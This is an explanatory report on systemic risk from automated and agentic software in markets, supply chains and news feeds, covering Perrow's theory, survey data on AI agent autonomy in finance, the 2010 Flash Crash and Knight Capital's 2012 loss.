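# Systemic risk from autonomous agents in supply chains, markets and information filtering

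## What are systemic risk and opaque infrastructure?

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, rather than one firm or machine, stops doing its job. The term comes from finance, where the collapse of one bank can cause others to fail even if they did nothing wrong. It now also applies to software that trades shares, sets prices, orders stock and chooses which news people read, often with nobody approving the individual decisions. Many firms and households depend on such software, which makes it infrastructure. It is often opaque infrastructure, because even the people who run it struggle to explain what it does.

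Automated systems can set off a chain of events without anyone approving their actions, even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a storm closes a port early on an ordinary weekday. A news app's ranking program moves the story to the top of several million feeds because the first readers are clicking on it. A trading program at an investment fund picks up the headline and sells shares in a shipping company within a second. By mid-morning, shoppers who saw the story are buying extra bottled water, and a supermarket's stock system responds to the jump in sales by tripling its order to the wholesaler.

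The three programs run the same loop. Each observes something (clicks, headlines, sales), decides, acts, and by acting changes what it and the others observe next. A higher ranking brings more clicks. The sale lowers the share price, and other trading programs treat the fall as new information. The wholesaler's software registers a surge in demand. This feedback can stabilise a system or destabilise it. A stock system that orders more when shelves empty and less when they fill corrects itself, whereas a ranking program that promotes whatever is already popular has nothing in its loop to counteract the effect. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, makes the same distinction: a mix of reinforcing and inhibiting signals usually settles into balance, while signals of only one sort can escalate out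 of control, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

### Agents, systems and filters

An autonomous agent is software that observes, decides and acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. Darius and colleagues count even a program that controls a heating system, so the term also covers trading programs much older than ChatGPT. Regulators who write about "agentic AI" mean something narrower. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, defines it as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex high-level goals independently, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Under both definitions, agents have more autonomy over the steps than over the goals. As of December 2025, Darius and colleagues knew of no software agent that set its own goals without some overall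 goal from its developers.

The term "autonomous agent" covers quite different systems. A fixed-rule program follows instructions such as "when stock falls below 40 units, order 100". A person wrote the rule, anyone with access can read it, and the same input gives the same output.

A learning algorithm develops its own rule from data or by trial and error. A simple example is tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. When used for pricing, it tries a price, records the profit, adjusts the score, and gradually comes to favour the high-scoring prices. *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity*, a post from CyberCat Institute, a group that builds economic simulations, places traditional trading and pricing algorithms at about this level of sophistication. The owner chooses the goal and the data but does not write the rule, and further training can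 change the program's answer to a case it has already handled.

In a language-model agent, a large language model makes the decisions. The agent takes instructions in ordinary language, reads documents and operates other software, so it can handle situations that nobody listed in advance. This flexibility makes it commercially attractive, but it also means nobody can fully specify beforehand what the agent will do. *The Mills Review*, written for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

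Writers on AI policy use "systemic risk" more loosely than bankers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses it for whatever results from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI, including effects on jobs. The EU's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from the models themselves. Both definitions are broader than the financial one, which concerns failure of the system itself, as when nobody can get a price in a stock market. A labour market with fewer openings for junior writers still functions. Failure can be sudden or gradual. Darius and colleagues give the examples of a blackout in an AI-run power grid and slow erosion through political polarisation on social media.

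That second type matters most for information filtering, which is the automated choice of what people see through feeds, search, summaries and moderation. A news feed has no obvious equivalent of a market crash. Its job is roughly to let people find out what is going on, and it could get steadily worse at that without ever going offline.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The best-known account of how well-run systems fail predates nearly all of this software. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he writes that four things failed there. Three of the failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they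 produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted, and all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who came to the problem fresh about two hours in.

Perrow attributed this to two properties of the plant. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways nobody planned because they sit close together, share a component or feed back on one another. Staff learn the state of such a system only indirectly. For example, a chemical plant has complex interactions if it uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. An assembly line lacks this property because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

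The other property is tight coupling, a link between parts so fast or direct that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Tightly coupled processes allow no delay, run in one fixed order and have little slack. Once started, they must finish within a certain time, according to *Normal Accidents*, a page about the book on the US health agency site AHRQ PSNet. A *Book Review* of Perrow's work compares the speed of events with human thinking time and describes coupling as loose if everything happens slowly by that measure.

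Perrow's kind of accident requires both complexity and tight coupling. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails everyone understands why, even if nobody can stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can cover for an absent teacher and the dean can retract a bad decision. In a system with both properties, small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw and then cascade while the staff are still working out what is happening. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, but he stresses that they are rare.

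Tight coupling and complexity also place conflicting demands on managers. Tight coupling calls for central command, because there is no time to confer and only those at the top can see the whole system, but complexity calls for local discretion, because only the people close to an unusual fault can make sense of it. Perrow found no clear solution short of expensive redesign. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) favours a modular design, which separates the parts so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others.

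Perrow's theory of normal accidents seems to fit trading programs, which act far faster than people can think and respond to one another. In the 2010 Flash Crash, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. But Perrow applied the theory more strictly than many who borrow it. He did not count the Fukushima disaster or the 2008 financial crisis as normal accidents, because in both cases the firms had ignored warnings. In his view, tight coupling let the losses of 2008 spread, but negligence and fraud did much to cause them.

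Perrow also took some comfort from the year 2000 computer bug. Many systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. Extensive repair work beforehand also helped. A rival school, High Reliability Theory, places more trust in training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organisation. Perrow reports that Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found High Reliability Theory inadequate, though Perrow is not a neutral source.

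*Normal Accidents* therefore supplies a question to ask of each system, and the answer will vary. For example, a supermarket whose staff review the orders each evening has hours of slack, while a trading program has almost none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI deployment must describe the actual interactions.

### When a tool becomes infrastructure

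A tool becomes infrastructure when others come to depend on it and the alternatives disappear. Suppose that in its first year the supermarket's stock system only advises a human buyer, who could do the job with a spreadsheet. Then suppliers start timing their production to the system's orders, the warehouse gives up its spare space, and the buyer retires without being replaced. Switching the system off would now empty the shelves, even if its software has not changed.

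Supply chains offer many places for this to happen. According to CyberCat Institute, a modern technology product can have hundreds of thousands of components from ten thousand suppliers, and the lack of one five-dollar part can stop an assembly line. A tool can also become indispensable without anyone deciding that it should. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, suggests that AI systems may come to deal more with each other than with people, because of factors such as speed, cost and availability, and so become more central than anyone intended. As for the loss of alternatives, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage "automation bias", the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny. That evidence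 concerns individuals and doesn't show whether whole firms lose the ability to work without their software.

Infrastructure is opaque when neither its users nor its operators can readily explain its decisions, and this can come about in three ways.

The model itself may be impossible to explain. An engineer can trace a rule-based program's conclusion back through its rules, but a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that may mean nothing individually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the inner workings of today's general-purpose models remain poorly understood. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) advises financial firms to adopt more explainable AI where feasible and to consider compensating controls where it is not.

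A system can also be opaque because its operator keeps it secret. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about their models, and companies in a supply chain dislike sharing confidential data with one another. If a firm keeps its pricing rule secret, the rule is opaque to outsiders even if it is simple.

In other cases, the behaviour may arise only from interaction between programs. Even if every program were public and readable, the joint result could still be a surprise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places systemic risk in these interactions, between systems that may each be working exactly as designed. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in a small experiment. They had one language model, GPT-4, write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. Another, GPT-3.5, then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles and, after each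 rewrite, tried to answer the questions from the latest version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The exact figures mean little now, because the models are old and asking for a funny version of an article invites some loss of fact. But accuracy fell a few points at a time, so an inspector who checked any single rewrite could easily have passed it.

The three need different remedies. Better science of neural networks will not give outsiders access to a company's records. A disclosure law can, but no record describes what twenty firms' programs will do to each other, so somebody has to observe or simulate the whole system. The FSB's consultation report notes that multiple agents may interact in unanticipated ways. Ramasamy replied in *Response to Consultation* that this point needed more detailed treatment, particularly for the points where one agent hands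 work to the next.

### Why each firm spends too little on safety

Usually nobody is paid to do that observing, because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's trading program has a 2% chance each year of setting off a serious market failure, and that £200,000 a year of extra testing would cut this to 1%. A failure would cost the firm £5 million and everyone else £95 million. The testing would save the firm an average of only £50,000 a year (1% of £5 million), so the firm declines it, even though it would save the firm and everyone else a combined £1 million a year (1% of £100 million), five times the price of the testing.

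Let *p*(*s*) be the chance of failure when a firm spends *s* on safety, *L* the firm's own loss from a failure and *E* the loss to others. The firm minimises its own expected cost, *s* + *p*(*s*)*L*, but the expected cost to society is *s* + *p*(*s*)(*L* + *E*). If each extra pound spent on safety reduces the chance of failure by less than the last, the firm spends too little, and the shortfall grows as *E* rises relative to *L*.

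Perrow calls a related pattern the "socialization of risk". In *Accidents, Normal* he describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully. It hired traders, cut its property inspectors and took on riskier buildings. The trading gains more than covered the extra claims, and the public faced more fires and explosions.

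Liability law, insurance and reputation all make the firm bear some of *E*, and Perrow wanted more of this. He noted that insurers used to promote safe practice because they paid the claims. But these pressures work only if somebody can trace the harm to its source. If ten firms' programs each act sensibly but together empty a market, it is unclear who should pay. Competition makes the problem worse. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous, adaptive agents to have an advantage over systems that keep a human in the loop, so a firm that slows its program down to protect the market may lose business to firms that don't.

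### Four routes to system-wide failure

Automated systems can fail together by four main routes, which often overlap.

- **Feedback:** agents react to changes that they or other agents caused, and each reaction enlarges the next.
- **Similar behaviour:** agents with separate owners respond to the same information in the same way at the same moment, a possibility that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).
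- **Shared suppliers:** many firms rely on one model, data feed or cloud company, so that a single fault or faulty update reaches all of them at once.
- **Lost fallback:** the people, skills and simpler systems that could take over when automation is off disappear through disuse, and an outage that was once a nuisance becomes a standstill.

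## How much do autonomous agents already decide?

Software makes a large share of the decisions in finance, supply chains and information filtering, but most of that software predates the current wave of AI. Trading programs, inventory systems and feed rankers follow fixed rules or learned scores and run on their own all day. Language-model agents are now common in offices, where they mostly advise people or do routine work, and few firms let them move money.

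### Language-model agents in finance

The most detailed figures on autonomy come from Britain. On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth survey of the subject. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies replied, and that 105 of them completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

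The regulators asked how much freedom the agents have. The answers add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several kinds:

- 80% had agents that support a decision made by a person.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules.
- 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", which need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

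The 46% may matter more for systemic risk than the 2% (about two firms) that made the headlines. Agents in the larger group are already autonomous and can do harm without breaking a rule, as the supermarket's stock system did when it tripled its order after the storm.

How much harm an agent can do depends on what it is permitted to do, and so far that is mostly office work. Productivity and coding agents were the most widely deployed. Only 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

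These figures come from firms describing their own systems, and the regulators presented them as evidence about the firms that took part. The survey also counts firms rather than decisions, so a small insurer counts as much as a bank with millions of customers. Nine per cent of 105 is about nine firms, whose agents could handle a large part of the country's payments or hardly any, depending on whether the nine include the largest banks or are all small start-ups. The share of firms using any kind of AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the regulators cautioned that both the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed.

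*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), a global survey published in April, gives a lower figure for agents, with 52% of financial firms adopting agentic AI. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes these firms as "already using" it, but more than half of them were still running pilots: 29% of all firms surveyed were piloting and 23% had gone further. The sample also leans towards young technology companies, with 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions, and adoption was higher among the fintechs, at 57% compared with 45%.

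The gap between Britain's 80% and the world's 52% probably reflects timing and wording as much as any British lead. The surveys were six months apart and drew on different kinds of firm, and respondents differ on whether an "agent" includes, for example, a coding assistant that edits files. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking adoption claims "with a pinch of salt", since banks have no clear definition and no good way to measure the return. The Cambridge survey supports the point about measurement, with 55% of financial firms and 76% of large institutions finding it difficult to measure the value of their AI.

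### Who lets an agent trade or pay?

Four of the largest trading firms, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, say they do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on a *Financial Times* story of 13 November. The article also notes that these firms can still depend heavily on outside AI suppliers.

Even when a person makes the final decision, agents can do much of the work that comes before it. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that some investment teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that research independently. Citadel encourages its stock-picking teams to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but not to come up with the investment case. Greg Bond, chief investment officer of the fund manager Man Group, warned of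 "cognitive surrender", in which employees come to depend on AI output.

That warning also applies to reading the survey. "Decision support" means that a person signs off, but the agent may have done most of the thinking. A manager who approves 99 of every 100 recommendations has still formally made all 100 decisions. If several funds' research agents read the same filings and reach the same view, the funds' managers may all sell at once, even though no agent traded autonomously. Counts of firms by autonomy level cannot detect this risk.

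St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their view fits the other evidence. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly, as Seers reports.

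The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the stability of the UK financial system, reached a similar view in November. It considered the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions to be limited so far, according to Business Quarter, and wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The committee is part of the Bank, which had run the October survey, so its judgement is probably not independent confirmation. The judgement also applies only to the time it was made. In April, the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* had told a parliamentary committee that risks were likely to rise, "potentially rapidly", because more firms intended to deploy advanced AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted in November that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents had shown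 how hard they are to control.

Customers' own agents could increase the number of decisions made by agents faster than banks' agents do. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is talking to companies that want to offer British consumers personal agents. The regulator's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. These are still largely plans, and several big American institutions are blocking them.

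财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限 戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news agency, describes the restrictions as of October 2026:

- Charles Schwab, a broker with $13.3 trillion of client assets, intercepts unauthorised agents that try to log in with a customer's password. It plans a controlled channel through which outside AI models could read balances and research but could not transfer money.
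- JPMorgan will not admit arbitrary outside agents to its systems.
- Citigroup does not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or trade directly on its digital platform.
- Bank of America's chief executive wants a person to take part in authorising any payment out.

The restrictions matter because agents, which are cheap to run and can work around the clock, might move bank deposits more readily than people do. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could set off a new kind of bank run by automatically moving customers' cash to wherever it earns most. American current accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%. The chief executive of Wells Fargo called the worry completely exaggerated, since customers can already switch easily online. Both men are guessing, because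 the banks' restrictions currently prevent agents from moving deposits on a large scale.

### The older machines that already trade

Very little of this restraint applies to older trading programs. Staff at the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2019), compared orders entered by hand with orders placed by software in 30 futures contracts and found that the automated share rose from 2013 to 2018. Gizmodo reports that software handled at least 70% of trades in seven of the study's eight product groups, including grain and metals, but less than that in livestock.

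Much ordinary share trading is now automated too, even in markets with many small investors. On India's National Stock Exchange, algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of cash share trading by value by the end of February 2025, according to Business Standard. People traded most of the value in that segment until 2023–24, although algorithms had dominated derivatives trading there for years.

The share depends on what one counts. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, estimated that high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of automated trading, made up between 24% and 43% of the value traded in a sample of 100 European shares in May 2013. CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a law firm's note on the study, explains that the two figures came from different methods applied to the same market.

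An automated order does not always mean an automated decision. A fund manager may decide to sell a million shares and leave a program to split the sale into thousands of small orders over the day, choosing when, where and in what amounts to sell. A market-making program, by contrast, continually posts prices at which it will buy and sell, and nobody chooses the individual trades. Figures for automated orders include both kinds, so they are a poor measure of how much judgement people have handed over, though they are a good measure of how fast the market can move without anyone stepping in.

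This distinction also helps to explain why regulators seem to contradict each other. In a February 2026 briefing for national supervisors, ESMA refers to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading. Eight months later, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that autonomous trading remained limited. Both can be right, because a trading program may use machine learning to predict the next price movement within a strategy and limits that people have fixed. Such a program uses AI but decides much less than a language-model agent that reads the news and chooses what to buy.

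### Supply chains

Evidence on supply chains is older and patchier, and many of the adoption figures come from companies that sell the software. Academic studies of individual firms are more reliable, although they cover few firms. In these studies, a program usually proposes decisions and a person amends them.

*Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies where software produced the first forecast and planners then adjusted it. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) studied a similar arrangement in five supermarkets, where a system recommended orders and managers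 could change them. Managers consistently moved some orders from busy days to quieter ones, partly because the system did not account for the work of handling the goods.

Some large retailers have since gone further. *How Amazon Automated Work and Put Its People to Better Use* (Kantrowitz, 2020) describes how Amazon's retail division moved much of its demand forecasting, stock ordering and price negotiation from employees to software under a programme called "Hands off the Wheel". Few companies have Amazon's data, warehouses and engineers, so the programme shows that this kind of automation is possible but is weaker evidence that it is common.

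Negotiation is the newest of these tasks. Walmart tried a chatbot from the software company Pactum on suppliers its buyers had little time to negotiate with individually. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot with 89 suppliers in Canada. The chatbot reached a deal with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and saved Walmart an average of 1.5% on the spending under negotiation. People set the limits and trade-offs in advance, such as how large a discount was worth earlier payment, and the chatbot settled terms within them. The pilot produced real contracts, but it came before today's language-model agents, and the first deals covered goods and services for Walmart's own use rather than products for its shelves. Walmart employees also co-wrote the article.

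### News and information

Feed ranking is the most completely automated of these decisions. A large social network arranges a different feed for each of hundreds of millions of people, often anew at each visit, which no staff of editors could do by hand. People choose the goal, such as time spent or predicted interest, and write the rules about banned content, while software makes the individual choices. In 2018 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time on the site. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user, but that version is also automated.

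AI assistants are a smaller but growing route to news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* surveyed people in 48 markets and found that 7% used AI chatbots for news each week, rising to 15% among those under 25. Many more people see AI summaries without looking for them. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher) surveyed six countries and found that 54% of people remembered seeing an AI-generated answer in a search during the past week. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary.

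The difference between 7% and 54% is largely because people have to choose to ask a chatbot for the news, whereas a search company can put a summary above everyone's results. These figures are more than a year old and AI use has grown since, so current levels are probably higher. Some people scroll past the summaries, so the share of people who are shown one overstates the share who rely on one.

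The evidence is therefore strongest for the oldest kinds of automation and weakest for newer agents in supply chains.

| Field | Decision | Typical autonomy | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Placing and timing orders | Mostly automated, within strategies and limits that people set | Good: regulator and exchange data, though some are old |
| Finance | Choosing trades with language-model agents | Rare; people decide, often with AI research | Fair: a small self-reported survey and firms' own statements |
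| Finance | Moving customers' money with language-model agents | Rare; several large US institutions restrict outside agents | Fair: the same survey and public statements by executives |
| Finance | Coding and office work | Agents common; they advise or act within preset rules | Fair: two self-reported surveys with different samples |
| Supply chains | Forecasting and reordering | Software proposes and staff amend; more automatic at Amazon | Mixed: careful studies of a few firms, mostly over ten years old |
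| Supply chains | Negotiating with suppliers | A chatbot settles terms within the buyer's limits | Weak: one early pilot, reported partly by Walmart staff |
| Information | Ranking feeds | Almost wholly automated; people set goals and content rules | Strong on the fact of automation, weaker on its effects |
| Information | Summarising and answering | Automated, with no editor checking each answer | Good on reach in 2025, but already dated |

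## How can trading programs crash a market?

Trading programs can crash a market when each one reacts to prices or volumes that the others have just changed. The best-documented case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which was over within about half an hour. It needed only programs with rules that their owners had chosen, not anything people would now call AI. Even so, staff at the two US market regulators, the CFTC for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares, took almost five months to explain it. They released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and their explanation is still the standard account.

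### The Flash Crash, step by step

Share prices were already falling that day amid worries about Greek government debt, and by mid-afternoon the main indices were down more than 4%. They then dropped another 5–6% in a few minutes and rebounded almost as fast, according to the regulators' summary, which *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints.

At 2:32 pm on 6 May, a fund manager, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price moves with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The firm owned many shares and wanted protection in case they fell further. It used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes. Within the previous year, the firm had made a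 sale at least this large using manual trading and several programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the 75,000 sold on 6 May.

Under the 9% rule, the program sold more when volume was high, as though high volume meant that the market could absorb more sales. But volume also rises when the same contracts keep changing hands. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If the buyers then pass those 900 among themselves ten times, they add 9,000 to the volume, and the program sells another 810 in response, although no new buyer has appeared.

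The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs avoid holding much for long. They built up a position of about 3,300 contracts, then began selling at about 2:41, competing with the fund for the remaining buyers. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the combined selling drove the E-mini down by about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

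Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall to shares. They bought futures, which had become cheap compared with the underlying shares, and sold the shares. SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, also fell by about 3%. Trading volumes suggest too that the fall spread from futures to shares. Between 2:45 and 2:50, trading in E-minis rose to eight times that in SPY, after adjusting for their different sizes, according to IFM (2011), an education body for the futures industry.

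The most intense phase lasted about 15 seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, and the price fell by another 1.7%. High-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts during this phase, about 49% of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators likened it to a game of hot potato. Other buyers had withdrawn, and outstanding offers to buy E-minis had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

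At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers returned. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb. No important news had arrived in those five seconds, which is one reason regulators later trusted circuit breakers so much.

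Individual shares kept falling after futures prices had begun to recover. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and staff had to decide whether to trust the data before restarting them. Each firm had a good reason to stop, but so many stopped at once that few buyers were left. Some orders to sell at the best available price were then filled at a cent or so, against placeholder quotes that dealers hadn't expected anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their value moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices had returned to reasonable levels by 3 pm.

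### The dispute over causes

Waddell & Reed's order attracted attention early. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that about 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 pm and 3 pm, and that regulators singled out one that had sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51. CME defended the order as ordinary hedging and pointed out that its 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. Several market participants in Euromoney's *Securities trading* also denied that the fund's sale had caused the crash.

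CME's percentages are weak evidence of how much the fund's program affected the market. A program that aims for 9% of volume will account for roughly 9% of volume however much it sells, and much of the volume that afternoon came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. It is more useful to compare the program's sales with the amount that the fast traders were willing to hold. As a group they rarely held more than 3,000 or 4,000 contracts, long or short, whereas the program had sold about 35,000 by the time the E-mini reached its low. The data firm Nanex raised a more serious objection after examining the fund's trades. It argued that the program had mostly waited for buyers instead of chasing the price down. If so, the fund's selling put pressure on the market, but other traders did most of the aggressive selling.

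In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the exchange's records to sort the accounts that traded that day by their behaviour, and classed 16 of more than 15,000 as high-frequency traders. The version published in 2017 compared 6 May with the three days before and found that these traders did not change their pattern as prices fell. They still bought, resold quickly and held little. This pattern helps buyers and sellers find each other on a calm day, but on 6 May it put one very large seller's contracts back on the market within minutes and raised the trading volume to which the fund's program was reacting.

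In April 2015 American prosecutors named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. His program posted large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they looked like heavy selling but almost never led to a trade. According to the criminal complaint, these orders made up between 20% and 29% of the visible sell orders for the E-mini on 6 May. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

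Sarao's plea is weak evidence that he caused the crash. He had switched his program off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and had used it on many other days without a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who reconstructed the day's order book in a 2017 paper, thought it highly unlikely that the spoofing caused the crash and found the data consistent with the regulators' original explanation. Sarao may have made an unsettled market slightly worse. The regulators' explanation seems the most likely, although they listed several conditions and did not estimate how much each contributed.

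### How feedback multiplies a fall

A simple formula shows why a modest trigger can have such a large effect. Say that some outside event lowers the price by 1%, and that this fall prompts sales which lower it by a further *k*%. The number *k* is the feedback gain, the size of the further change that a system's own reaction adds to each unit of change. The second fall prompts more sales and lowers the price by *k* × *k*, or *k*²%. The third round adds *k*³%, and so on, so the total fall *T*, as a percentage of the starting price, is

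*T* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Everything after the first 1 is the whole series again, multiplied by *k*. So *T* = 1 + *kT*, which rearranges to

*T* = 1/(1 − *k*)

for any *k* from 0 up to but not including 1. With *k* = 0.5 a 1% shock becomes a 2% fall, and with *k* = 0.9 it becomes 10%. When *k* is 1 or more the rounds stop shrinking, the series has no finite total, and the fall continues until something outside the loop ends it, such as a trading halt or a buyer who doesn't care what the programs are doing.

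| Feedback gain *k* | Fall after 5 rounds of reaction | After 20 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 8.9% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 6.0% | 21% | No limit within the formula |
| 1.1 | 7.7% | 64% | No limit within the formula |

The higher *k* already is, the more a further increase adds to the total fall. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the total from 2% to 2.5%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 takes it from 5% to 10%. A market can therefore absorb a lot of additional automation with little visible change and then become fragile after a small increase. It is also hard to tell early on how far prices will fall. After five rounds, a fall that will stop by itself at 10% looks fairly similar to one that won't stop at all.

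*k* depends on how much selling a 1% fall triggers and how much selling it takes to lower the price by 1%. If programs sell 5,000 contracts after a 1% fall, and it takes sales of 10,000 contracts to lower the price by 1%, then *k* is 0.5. If half the buyers leave, sales of 5,000 contracts are enough to lower the price by 1%, and *k* rises to 1, even though the selling programs have not changed. This is why the disappearance of buyers on 6 May was so dangerous, and why an estimate of *k* from a quiet month is a poor guide to its value when buyers are leaving.

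The formula does not include speed, so a loop with *k* = 0.9 produces a total fall of 10% whether each round takes a second or a week. But speed can affect *k*. If each round takes a week, pension funds have time to notice that shares are cheap, and their buying lowers *k*. They cannot react in time when a round takes a second.

The formula assumes that *k* is constant, but in real markets it changes as buyers leave when they are frightened and return when prices look very low. Nobody can calculate *k* for the Flash Crash from the size of the fall, because nobody observed how far prices would have fallen without the programs' reactions. The formula is useful mainly for asking whether a new kind of trader will sell as prices fall, and how many buyers will remain when it does.

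### Knight Capital: one firm's disaster

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight's software was badly broken, unlike the fund's program in 2010, which did what its owner had asked.

The SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital describes the fault. Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one. The new code reused an old on/off setting, which on the eighth server still switched on a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares filled and had not retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders, and turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades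 in 154 stocks.

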